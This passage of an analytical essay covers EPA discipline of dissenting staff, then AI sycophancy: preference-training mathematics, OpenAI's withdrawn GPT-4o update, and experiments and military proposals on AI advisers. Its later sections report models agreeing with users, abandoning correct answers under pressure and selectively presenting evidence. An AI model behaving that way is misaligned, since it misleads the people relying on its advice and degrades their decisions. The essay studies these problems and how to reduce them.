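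The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) responded much more harshly to a similar letter, which its staff published on 30 June 2025 and addressed to their head, Lee Zeldin. Volcovici counted 278 signers, 174 of whom gave their full names. The EPA employees' *Declaration of Dissent* (2025) accused the agency of using its announcements for partisan messages and of contradicting its own scientific assessments of asbestos, mercury and greenhouse gases. It also objected to a "culture of fear", the break-up of the research office and the closure of programmes for heavily polluted communities.

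The EPA first responded that career staff briefed Zeldin on the latest research before he made decisions, according to WTTW News' *EPA Employees Put Names to ‘Declaration of Dissent’ Over Agency Moves* (2025). Three days after the letter appeared, the agency put signers on leave, 139 of them according to Newsday. Zeldin said they had used their official titles on a letter "riddled with misinformation", and that the agency had "zero tolerance" for officials who unlawfully undermined the policies of an elected government.

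Zeldin's staff had already advised against punishment. E-mails obtained by Bogardus (2026) for *Zeldin disciplined EPA dissenters after ethics office found no ‘concern’* show that the head of the ethics office wrote on 1 July that the signers were "simply exercising their first amendment rights". The next day an agency lawyer warned that the letter was probably protected speech and that managers should take no action against the signers. The EPA later told Bogardus for *Trump EPA punished dissenters despite ‘legal risk’ warning* (2026) that this advice was preliminary and concerned the risk of a lawsuit, not whether the agency would lose one. An outside employment lawyer pointed out that Zeldin's team may also have received other advice.

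The agency charged signers with "conduct unbecoming of a federal employee". In one dismissal notice, the EPA (2025) complained that the signer had not provided "sufficient empirical or statistical data" for the declaration's claims. The declaration linked to agency announcements and news reports for many of its specific claims, but its broadest claim, that Zeldin's actions endangered public health, was a judgement that would have needed much more support. Kaeding (2026) reports in *Former EPA staff sue over First Amendment firings* that the agency did not say which of the declaration's details were false. Like NASA's managers, the agency put the burden of proof on the people who raised concerns.

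Accounts differ on how many people it punished. The main union counted 15 dismissals and more than 50 two-week unpaid suspensions. A June 2026 letter from Democratic senators, published by Senator Murray's office (2026), gives 20 dismissals and over 140 suspensions. Those figures total more than 160 people, but the same letter puts the number placed on leave at roughly 140, so the union's count is more credible.

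Six of the dismissed staff appealed in December 2025 to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears such cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fired EPA Employees File First Amendment Challenges at MSPB* (2025). Fifteen suspended employees complained to another federal watchdog in April 2026, according to Mehta (2026), in *EPA Staff Challenge Suspensions Over Critical Open Letter*. Seven more dismissed staff sued in federal court in the summer of 2026. Their lawyers say the agency singled out recent recruits because those recruits could not appeal to the Board. A union also sued in late September, alleging that the agency ended the union's bargaining rights partly to make signers easier to discipline, according to Wagner (2026), in *EPA union sues management over contract termination*.

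PEER, which helps represent some of the dismissed staff, says people who signed similar letters at NASA and the National Science Foundation faced no discipline. The federal disaster agency put more than a dozen signers on leave for eight months and then reinstated them. All these agencies were part of the same administration, so its political aims did not require the EPA to respond as it did. An elected government may set policy that its scientists dislike and dismiss officials who refuse to carry it out. The EPA signers had objected to policy in their own time, which is dissent rather than disobedience. About 100 of them had withheld their names for fear of retaliation, and the dismissals must have confirmed that fear.

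### Why science can afford to be slow

The damage an error does depends on how long it lasts and how much harm it causes each day. OPERA's mistake lasted five months and mostly wasted physicists' time. Bomber Command lost 492 aircraft over a slightly shorter period in a campaign against Berlin that was not achieving its aim.

Scientists also do not all have to act on the same belief. While some laboratories pursue a false idea, others can ignore it or work on a rival one, so a mistake rarely takes over an entire field. Scientists can therefore wait for more evidence, which helps protect true but surprising findings from hasty rejection. An army usually has to commit to one plan at a time, and it cannot fight the battle again with a better one. If a general waited for the same degree of certainty, the enemy would often act first.

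Scientists lose this advantage once other people act on their findings. In the 1980s many doctors gave drugs such as flecainide to heart-attack patients with irregular heartbeats. The drugs made the heartbeat more regular, and doctors assumed this would save lives. An American trial tested the assumption by giving some patients flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, and others a placebo. An independent board watched the results as they came in, and in 1989 the researchers stopped this part of the trial early. By the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. Continuing to the planned end of the trial would have given a more precise answer, but more patients would have died.

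The NIH and the EPA are in a similar position. The EPA's limit for a chemical in drinking water is a minimum standard for the whole country. Some states set stricter limits, but if the national limit is too lax, people in the other states keep drinking the water until the EPA corrects the limit. In this respect the agency's decisions are more like a commander's orders than a journal's articles, and its leaders have more need than a journal editor to hear quickly that they may be wrong.

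## Why AI advisers agree with their users, and what it does to decisions

AI advisers often side with their users, even though, unlike human subordinates, they have no promotion to lose by contradicting a general or an agency head. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had voted that every one of these writers was in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

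### Three forms of sycophancy

*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) divides sycophancy into informational, cognitive and affective types, in which a system uncritically goes along with a user's factual claims, judgements or feelings, respectively. Decisions made in the bombing war show roughly what each type would mean for a military staff.

An AI adviser may accept a false fact. In July 1941 the Air Staff assumed that bombers would miss a railway yard by 600 yards on average. If it had asked an AI adviser how many bombers the attack would need, the adviser could have calculated the number correctly from that figure without questioning it. An adviser may also endorse bad reasoning, such as Cherwell's inference that destroying houses would break the German spirit. Or it may flatter the user by calling a plan bold and its author far-sighted, which need not involve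 any claim about the bombing or its effects.

Agreement alone does not prove sycophancy, since the user may be right. A better test is to change only the user's opinion and see whether the answer changes. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, did this with 1,591 quarrels, each told once from each side. In 25% of the quarrels, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, with its default settings, told each party that they were not at fault.

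Sycophancy also differs from hallucination, in which a language model produces false information whatever the user believes. A sycophantic adviser can mislead using only true statements, by leaving out those that count against the user. Du and colleagues point out that human flattery often has an audience that may ridicule it, whereas a conversation with an AI system rarely has a witness.

### How preference training can produce it

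A language model first learns to predict text. In preference training, developers then show judges pairs of answers and ask which is better. They use the choices to give each answer a reward, a number that stands for how much judges like it. The usual way to connect rewards with choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

chance that judges prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

The chance that judges prefer one answer to another is the logistic function of the difference between the two answers' rewards. If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. If judges prefer an agreeable answer to a candid one 60% of the time, the difference must be ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41.

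The developers then adjust the model so that it earns high rewards, with a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour. A number called beta (β) sets the size of the penalty. The best possible result under these terms gives each answer a probability proportional to:

original probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

For two answers, this multiplies the original odds by e^(difference in reward ÷ β). With β at 0.1, a difference of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by about 58, so a model that began by agreeing half the time would end up agreeing 98% of the time. The table gives the results for other preferences and values of β, all starting from even odds.

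| Judges prefer the agreeable answer | Model agrees, β = 1 | Model agrees, β = 0.5 | Model agrees, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% of the time | 52% | 54% | 69% |
| 55% of the time | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% of the time | 60% | 69% | 98% |

When the penalty is weak, training greatly exaggerates a slight preference. A model can therefore learn to agree with its users even if the judges aren't vain and prefer the agreeable answer only slightly more than half the time.

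These figures rest on the strong assumptions that the two answers differ only in how far they agree with the user, that the judges' preference is the same on every question, that the developers estimate the rewards exactly, and that training reaches the mathematical optimum. Real training usually stops well short of that optimum, and developers also reward other qualities, so 98% is not a forecast for any actual model.

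Training can also make a model less agreeable. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the agreeable answer is false. Judges who can check it choose the true answer 90% of the time, while judges who can't check it choose the agreeable one 60% of the time. If a fifth of the judges can check, each answer wins half the comparisons and training has no effect. If two-fifths can, the agreeable answer wins only 40% of the comparisons, and with β at 0.1 the model would give it about 2% of the time. The same training could therefore produce a model that corrects its users on arithmetic but agrees with them on strategy, as Prendergast's yes-men would.

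It is less clear how much of the sycophancy in real models comes from this process. Naveed and Fain cite evidence that people who compare answers sometimes favour the agreeable one even when it is no more truthful. But *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) lists preference training as only one of four possible causes. A model may also treat a request for help as a request for support, or continue a conversation to fit what the user has already written. There is also evidence that a user's stated opinion can, late in the model's processing of a question, override what the model has learned. These causes may operate together, and nobody has yet measured the share of each.

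### OpenAI's withdrawn update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. Users soon shared examples of the updated model praising terrible ideas, and the company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained what had happened on 2 May, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company thought that this and several other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the release, the new version had done well on standard tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead with the release. None of the tests it used to make that decision measured sycophancy.

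The trial could not have caught this fault, because people who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly. Relying on their ratings was like judging a raid by the bomber crews' own reports. OpenAI's explanation is consistent with the mathematics of preference training, but the company had made several changes at once, so we cannot tell from this episode how much the thumbs-up reward contributed by itself.

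### Measurements of newer models

Naveed and Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini on published collections of questions under each of four sets of instructions. In one test, a simulated user kept pressing the model to accept a wrong answer.

| | Told to put accuracy first | No special instructions | Told to agree gently | Told to agree strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on general knowledge, without pressure | 53% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
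| Correct after repeated pressure | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |
| Told both sides of a quarrel they were not at fault | 19% | 25% | 41% | 63% |
| Praised work more when the user said they liked it | 65% | 95% | 92% | 90% |

The first row shows that the instructions barely changed what the model knew, so the differences in the second row come from the model giving way to the user. The last row covers only comparisons where one piece of feedback was clearly more positive, so 50% would mean that the user's opinion made no difference. On that measure the ordinary version was as sycophantic as the versions instructed to agree, though it was much better at sticking to a correct answer. A user who has seen a model stick to a correct answer therefore can't assume that its praise is reliable.

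Because the simulated user in the pressure test was always wrong, a model that never changed its answer would get a high score, even though it would be a poor adviser to someone who had found a real mistake.

Other measurements cover more models in less depth. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 messages to 54 models from eight companies. In each message, the writer described a decision and said which way they were leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the writer's leaning than against it, and this imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024.

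The test most like giving a model a commander's order comes from business. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) gave Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a DeepSeek chat model managerial problems that included instructions based on flawed assumptions. Some models challenged the assumptions and others tended to comply, so an organisation's choice of model may matter as much as how its staff use it. But the study used only 30 business scenarios, too few to rank the models reliably, and AI companies replace their models every few months.

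GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, and older than the one Naveed and Fain used to mark their participants' writing. Larger and newer models may resist pressure better, but none of these studies tested that.

### An experiment on 30 kinds of decision

A sycophantic answer does harm only if someone acts on it or becomes surer of a mistake because of it. Conlon and Schwardmann ran the broadest experiment so far on how sycophancy affects decisions. They gave 1,510 American adults ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill, dividing money between a savings account and shares, and choosing how much of $3 to send to a stranger. In most tasks, participants' decisions affected how much they earned.

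Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger a little or a lot. In about a third of the tasks, they then decided immediately. In another third, they talked with a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for about three minutes before deciding. In the rest, they talked with the same chatbot, but the experimenters had instructed it to help people feel confident in their leaning.

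The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. Of the arguments it raised, 62% supported the participant's leaning, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. Even so, it moved people towards the middle. Participants who leaned towards a higher number chose one 0.11 standard deviations lower than they would have without the chat, and those who leaned towards a lower number chose one 0.10 higher. Without a chat, the two groups' choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the chat narrowed that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth.

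A narrower gap is not necessarily an improvement, because a generous person and a thrifty one may both be right about what they want. Better evidence that the advice helped comes from the tasks with a correct answer, where the chat reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot helped because it gave people useful information as well as agreeing with them. More than a third of its arguments went against the participant's leaning, and these were the arguments the participant was most likely to have overlooked. So a commander can still learn from an adviser's reasons even when its approval is almost worthless as evidence.

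When the experimenters made the chatbot more sycophantic, the share of supporting arguments rose to 77% and the narrowing almost disappeared. People's choices were still no more extreme than they would have been without advice. But people became even more certain of their decisions than after talking to the ordinary chatbot, though their errors seem to have fallen by less. An adviser that raises confidence more than accuracy poses a different danger from one that pushes people to extremes, and measuring how extreme their choices are would not detect it.

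Few researchers expected these results. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 of them, and 82% predicted that the ordinary chatbot would push people further apart. Only six predicted both that the chatbot would bring people together and that more sycophancy would work against this.

### Experiments that found harm

Batista and Griffiths studied how people test a hypothesis, which is closer to the work of an intelligence analyst. They showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to guess the underlying rule, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, people stated a guess, rated their confidence in it and received another example. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" and then sees 8, 10, 12 will feel the guess was right, although the example fits the true rule just as well.

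| Source of the examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (scale of 0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| A random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| A chatbot told to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| A chatbot told to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| An ordinary chatbot (GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot did about as much damage as one instructed to confirm whatever people thought. The random list made people much less confident, which was justified because most of their guesses were wrong.

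Batista and Griffiths also proved that this can happen to a person who reasons perfectly. Suppose someone thinks the rules "up by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely. Every example of the first rule goes up by two, and suppose one in five random examples of the second does too (an invented figure). By Bayes' rule, each example that goes up by two multiplies the odds on the first rule by five, so after two such examples that rule has a 96% probability. But if the chatbot chose the examples to fit the person's guess, they would have gone up by two under either rule, so the odds should have stayed even. The person's only mistake is believing the examples were chosen at random.

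More people dropped out of the group with the random list, and they may have been the ones who were struggling. Even if all of them had failed, roughly a quarter of that group would still have found the rule, about four times the rate with the ordinary chatbot. A more important limitation is that everyone was given examples, so the experiment shows that selected evidence is much worse than a fair sample, but not whether the chatbot's examples were worse than having none.

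Cheng and colleagues studied decisions about other people. In their most realistic experiment, 800 participants each discussed a quarrel from their own life with an AI model that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it. On a seven-point scale, those who received affirmation rated themselves about one point more "in the right" and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Two further experiments, with 1,605 people who imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel, found larger effects. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% apologised or admitted fault after disapproving advice, compared with 50% after affirming advice.

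These experiments had no neutral group, so the results would look much the same if disapproval made people humbler and affirmation did nothing. Cheng and colleagues considered using neutral replies, but found that people often took them as approval. It is also hard to say which participants in the realistic experiment ended up judging their quarrels better, because nobody else had heard both sides. In the imagined quarrels, the forum's readers had judged the person to be in the wrong, so reluctance to apologise there is better evidence of harm.

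The evidence on political attitudes is mixed. Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) had people discuss divisive political issues with AI models. Batista and Griffiths report that after brief conversations with the sycophantic models in this study, people held more extreme views, felt more certain of them and thought better of their own intelligence. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the study's standard models had no effect on attitudes, and that models explicitly instructed to agree or disagree shifted them only sometimes.

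### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each experiment compared.

| Decision | Sycophantic advice compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 economic and social choices | No advice | Less extreme choices and smaller errors |
| Finding a rule | Random examples of the true rule | Far fewer people found it, and their confidence rose |
| Personal quarrels | Advice that disapproved | People felt more in the right and were less willing to apologise |

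The first row compares a sycophantic adviser with no adviser, and the other two compare it with a different source of advice. A sycophantic adviser can be better than none and still worse than another source. Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of their two chatbots points the same way as the studies that found harm, since the more sycophantic one did less good. They did not test an even-handed chatbot. Across their tasks, the gap narrowed by about 0.011 standard deviations more for each percentage point drop in the share of supporting arguments. If that continued down to an even split, the gap would narrow by about 0.35 standard deviations instead of 0.22, though this goes beyond what they measured.

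The tasks also differed in how much the chatbot could contribute. It could explain how tax bands work to somebody estimating a tax bill, which would help however politely it agreed with them. In the number puzzle it contributed little except its choice of examples, so nothing made up for bad ones. In a quarrel it had only the user's account. The choice of model probably matters less here, because GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 both moved people towards the middle in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment.

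The studies agree that flattery seems to affect people's judgement less than the other two forms of sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices best and flattery predicted them worst. Cheng and colleagues made some replies warm and others machine-like, and the tone made no difference to how right people thought they were. In the number puzzle, a chatbot told to make people feel clever did no worse than the ordinary one. Users can recognise flattery and allow for it, but can't easily tell when the adviser has left out an argument.

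### What users like

If users always preferred more sycophancy, companies would have a steady reason to provide it. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones, and were more willing to use the same source again. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss topics such as the four-day week with their four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Participants were less satisfied with the version that put accuracy first than with the ordinary version (an average of 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41), and trusted it less.

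However, the versions instructed to agree scored no better than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants even found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful, by 0.07 points out of 5. Approval therefore seems to rise between a candid adviser and an ordinary one, and then level off. If so, preference training would push models towards about their present level of sycophancy but not much beyond it, and companies would have no reason to reduce it. This would also explain why Conlon and Schwardmann found no trend since 2024.

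Users may not dislike candour itself. Naveed and Fain's instructions changed the model's tone along with its willingness to disagree, so people may have objected to how it corrected them. Candour also had little visible benefit in their study. People changed their opinions about as often whichever version they talked to, and when another 198 people used the four versions to improve their e-mails, the final drafts were about equally good. However, the candid version left people less sure of their opinions in 14% of discussions, compared with 4% for the ordinary one. For a commander, becoming less sure might be the most valuable effect.

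### How far this applies to commanders

The participants in these experiments were ordinary adults, mostly American, who spent a few minutes on a problem chosen for them. None of the experiments recruited officers, intelligence analysts or experienced managers. Ozturk Birim and colleagues used managerial problems, but tested the models' answers, not what managers did with them.

Experts might do better than these participants because they know enough to spot a weak or missing argument, but they might also do worse. A general who has spent a year on a plan is more attached to it than a volunteer is to a guess about a tax bill, and Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy may have stronger effects where a person's identity or self-esteem is at stake. Experts also have less to learn from the kind of information that made up for the chatbot's sycophancy in their experiment. After the chat,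 participants who had initially misunderstood a task moved towards the middle by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 for those who had understood it, though that difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, the people who know a subject best would benefit least from a sycophantic adviser, even though it would agree with them just as much.

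## Designing AI advisers that help correct errors

Armed forces are already giving language models to the people these experiments left out. Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender* reports that in December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that first offered Google's Gemini and later added versions of xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT. The Pentagon's chief technology officer claimed that the platform grew from 80,000 users in December 2025 to 1.5 million by June 2026, out of a workforce of about 3.5 million (*Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026)). Some of the work is clerical, such as writing evaluation reports and medal citations. But on 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies to run AI on its classified networks, partly to "augment warfighter decision-making", as Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) reports.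 The Dutch army is developing its own model, DefGPT.

### What military writers fear

*Digital Yes-Men* (Kwik, 2025) is an early attempt to work out how sycophantic AI would affect an army. Kwik expects it to reinforce a commander's existing biases immediately and, over time, to make the whole organisation trust the model too much. The Asser Institute, where Kwik studies international law, gives the example of a model telling an officer that a target is clear of civilians when a family has just moved in to shelter from the bombing. This mistake would be sycophantic only if the model had a report of the family. Without that report, a candid model would have made the same mistake, and the remedy would be better reconnaissance.

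The Chinese army's newspaper, PLA Daily, called AI sycophancy a "severe threat" on 9 June 2026, Liu reported in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. AGC Communication News' *CINA. Allarmi sulla IA Sicofante in teatro di combattimento* describes the newspaper's proposed remedies. It wanted the army to test whether models keep to the facts under pressure before using them. It also wanted models that advise commanders to have to set out their main assumptions, the evidence against them and the alternatives, and staff to check the answers against other models.

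*Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement* (Srivatsan, 2026), by a retired Indian naval officer, draws its examples from the war that the United States and Israel fought with Iran in 2026. Srivatsan argues that AI planning tools produced unwelcome scenarios, such as Iran closing the Strait of Hormuz, but gave them low confidence and left them in annexes. He blames this partly on sycophancy, but he shows no case in which a tool's output changed with a commander's opinion. He attributes one of his main examples, an American strike on a school in Minab, to satellite images taken before the building became a school, but outdated images would mislead a candid adviser too.

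Other writers worry more about automation bias, in which people defer to a machine even when it is wrong. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that this bias erodes the judgement commanders build through practice. In sycophancy, the machine defers to the person instead. The two can combine when a commander gives a model his own opinion, the model repeats it, and he defers to the answer because it came from a computer.

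Older weapons provide some evidence about automation bias. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the army's use of Patriot with the navy's use of a similar system, AEGIS, and concluded that an organisation's training and doctrine affect how much operators over-rely on a machine. Kwik, Srivatsan and PLA Daily offer arguments rather than measurements, and the experiments relevant to their remedies mostly used civilian questions.

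### Keeping the commander's opinion out of the question

In Prendergast's model of yes-men, a manager learns most when the worker does not know her view. This is hard to arrange with a staff officer who has worked for the same general for a year, but a language model can start each conversation knowing nothing about the user. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, tested how much this helps.

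Researchers wrote 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten statements that implied an answer. Some statements were plain claims, and others began with "I believe" or "I am convinced". The researchers put all 440 versions to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had two language models score the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15. Replies to the questions showed almost no sycophancy. Scores for the statements were 24 percentage points higher, and they rose as the user expressed more certainty.

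Dubois and colleagues then tried to reduce the sycophancy that the statements produced. The right-hand column shows their estimates converted to odds, with the untreated statements set at 1.

| What happened to the user's statement | Odds of a more sycophantic score |
|---|---|
| The model answered it directly | 1 |
| The model answered, with an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.54 |
| The model rewrote it as a question, then answered | 0.38 |
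| A second model rewrote it and passed on only the question | 0.19 |

The last method probably worked best because the answering model never saw the user's opinion. The weaker result for the instruction fits *SWAY* (2026), which found that telling models not to be sycophantic often had little effect and made some models worse. Longer instructions may do better. One in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tells the model to treat the user's claims "as hypotheses to evaluate", and Naveed and Fain's instruction to put accuracy first made GPT-5.4-mini much less likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure.

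The experiment in *Ask Don't Tell* shows that the replies became less deferential, but not that they became more accurate, because the questions had no clear answers. None of the questions concerned war. The scoring depended on language models, two of which were among the three being tested.

Automatic rewriting could also remove information. A general who says "I think the enemy is in the wood" from his headquarters is giving an opinion, but a scout who says it after hearing engines there is giving evidence. The software would need to keep what the person observed and remove only what he concluded. Another difficulty is that the military version of ChatGPT keeps conversations from projects lasting months in one place, so even when a commander asks a neutral question, the stored files may contain an opinion he gave earlier.

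### Training a model to disagree

Developers can change preference training so that a model earns less reward for agreeing with a false claim. The danger is that it learns to recognise a particular phrase instead of the situation. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, looked for signs of this in 106 models. He asked each about 20 personal decisions between two reasonable options, such as what to name a cat, and changed only the wording:

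| Wording | Average change in agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | (baseline) |
| "Luna is the better choice, right?" | −7 |
| "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" | +20 |
| "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" | +24 |

In most of the major model families, older versions agreed more when the user added "right?" and newer ones agreed less. This apparent progress did not extend to stated preferences, which made 105 of the 106 models agree more. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less often after "right?" but 48 points more often after "I've settled on it".

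Parikh's result seems to conflict with *Ask Don't Tell*, in which more certain users received more sycophantic replies. But users in Parikh's study who said they had settled the matter also got more agreement, so the form of the sentence seems to matter as well as how sure the user sounds. Parikh cannot tell whether the newer models learned to resist a phrase or made some broader judgement. If developers trained against requests like "right?", a test with the same wording would overstate their success. He recommends changing the test's wording for each new release.

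A model can also learn to resist correction too much. Suppose an officer challenges 100 of a model's answers and is right 60 times. A model that always gives way ends up with 60 correct answers, and one that never does ends up with 40. A model that accepts 90% of the good corrections and 20% of the bad ones ends up with 86, because it fixes 54 wrong answers and keeps 32 right ones. Developers therefore need tests in which the user is sometimes right. *AfriSyCo* (2026) mentions one, SycoBench-600, that scores resistance to misleading pressure separately from willingness to accept a genuine correction.

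An army would also have to test models on its own questions. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found that sycophancy in medicine varied more between questions than between models. Models gave in on 16.6% of questions about epidemiology and risk factors, compared with 1.8% to 5.5% in other categories. A model with a good average score could therefore still have a serious weakness in, say, damage assessment.

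It is less clear how much a user's military rank would matter. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that users' opinions could override a model's knowledge regardless of the expertise they claimed, but *Why LLMs Give In* found that the user's role affected the result. Testers could settle this for a particular model by giving it the same claim from a user described as a private and from one described as a general.

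### A model as devil's advocate

Srivatsan wants every plan to go through a "Dissent Mode", in which the model argues against the commander's preferred course. Forrest Woolley and Richard McConnell, who teach at the US Army's staff college, propose a similar "Chief Skeptic" in *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Such a model has no career to lose, and an officer can consult it alone before a meeting, when he can change his mind without embarrassment.

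In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang and colleagues gave groups a recommendation from one AI system, then had a language model argue against either that recommendation or the group's majority opinion. They found some evidence that arguing against the recommendation helped groups judge when to rely on the AI system. This is encouraging for reducing automation bias, but it is weaker evidence that a devil's advocate would help a commander who is attached to his own plan.

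In the number puzzle described earlier, people found the rule less often with a chatbot told to contradict them than with random examples. An adviser that provides a fair sample of the evidence may therefore be more useful than one that opposes whatever the user believes.

If an AI adviser is required to object, the commander learns nothing from the fact that it did, as with a human devil's advocate. Srivatsan's best suggestion addresses this by having the commander write down, before an operation, observable conditions that would prove the plan's main assumptions wrong. A model could help draft these conditions, and staff could then look for them. Srivatsan also wants an officer outside the normal chain of command to certify that the commander has considered the objections, but that officer could easily sign without reading them. By Srivatsan's account, AI systems suggested about 42 targets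 an hour in the Iran war, which would have given a single reviewer about 86 seconds for each.

### Stating confidence and keeping score

Stating a risk as a probability helps only if somebody checks the number against results. Woolley and McConnell would have the model reject vague words such as "likely" and require a probability. They think a number would have made the decision to launch *Challenger* nearly impossible to defend. But NASA's managers already had a number. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, recorded that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000, while working engineers put it closer to one in 100.

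One way to check is the Brier score, the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose an adviser is 90% confident in each of 20 raids, and 14 succeed. Its score is:

(14 × 0.1² + 6 × 0.9²) ÷ 20 = 0.25

The confident forecasts scored no better than saying 50% every time, which would also have scored 0.25. Saying 70% every time would have scored better, at 0.21. If the true rate had been 90%, the chance of 14 or fewer successes would have been about 1%. The commander should therefore treat the adviser's "90%" as closer to 70% until he has more data.

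Some intelligence services have kept such records. Mandel and Barnes, in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian analysts and found that they were generally good, though the analysts were somewhat less confident than they should have been. Language models need similar checks. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that the original model's probabilities on a set of exam questions closely matched how often it was right. Later training, which included preference training, weakened the match.

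Each new model starts without the track record that a human analyst may build over a career. Staff could test a new model on old questions, but only if they kept the evidence as it stood at the time and the model had not learned the outcomes in training. The outcomes must also be measured independently. If staff judged raids by crew reports, and crews nearly always reported success, a model that always predicted success would score very well.

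### Recording the advice that people reject

A log of the model's advice and the commander's decisions and reasons would let an inquiry find ignored warnings and check whether officers rejected mostly good advice or bad. Historians could partly defend Harris because his officers had written their replies on the scientists' reports. The case for logging AI advice still rests on precedents like this rather than experiments.

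A log of rejected advice will have gaps. Staff can see what happens when a commander orders a raid against the model's recommendation, but if he refuses a raid it recommended, they may never know whether it would have succeeded. Officers may also stop consulting the model if they expect their superiors to use the log against them. An inspector outside the chain of promotion could keep the log, as NASA does for pilots' reports.

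The log also lets an auditor test whether the model's advice depends on the commander's opinion. The auditor takes a stored question, reverses the commander's opinion, leaves the facts alone and puts it to the same model again. If the advice reverses too, the model was following the commander. Auditors cannot retest a human staff officer this way.

### Training the people who ask

Kwik thinks that designers can never remove sycophancy completely, so armies must also train users. The Asser Institute's summary suggests teaching officers to avoid language that triggers agreement. Teaching them specific phrases to avoid is risky, because Parikh found that the effect of "right?" reversed between generations of models. The safest rule is for users to leave out their own opinions.

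*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) offers four questions that anyone can ask about a confident answer. Under what conditions does it hold? What would change the number? How is it most likely to be wrong? What did its makers deliberately leave out? These questions do not depend on the model's quirks, and an officer can also ask them of a human expert.

People forget their training when they are tired or hurried. Software that rewrites statements automatically does not depend on anyone's memory, so it should do that job where it can. Users still need training for what software cannot do, such as deciding how to proceed when the network fails. In *Balancing Performance and Cognitive Dependence*, Delaporte (2026) warns that military AI depends on systems that are fragile in wartime.

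### Did the raid succeed?

In this invented example, a planner sends 100 bombers to attack a railway yard at night. Ninety-four return, and 80 of their crews report bombing the yard and seeing large fires. The planner gives these reports to an AI adviser and asks whether the raid succeeded.

An affirming adviser would reply, "Yes, it looks like a clear success. Of the crews who returned, 85% bombed the yard, and many saw large fires. The yard is probably out of action, so you can move on to the next target."

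A correcting adviser would reply: "I can't tell from these reports. Eighty crews believed they had bombed the yard, but crews who bombed the wrong place would probably have believed that too. The fires could be decoys. If you have to decide tonight, I would keep the yard on the target list. A daylight photograph of the yard would help most. Do you need to know whether the bombs hit it, or whether trains have stopped using it?"

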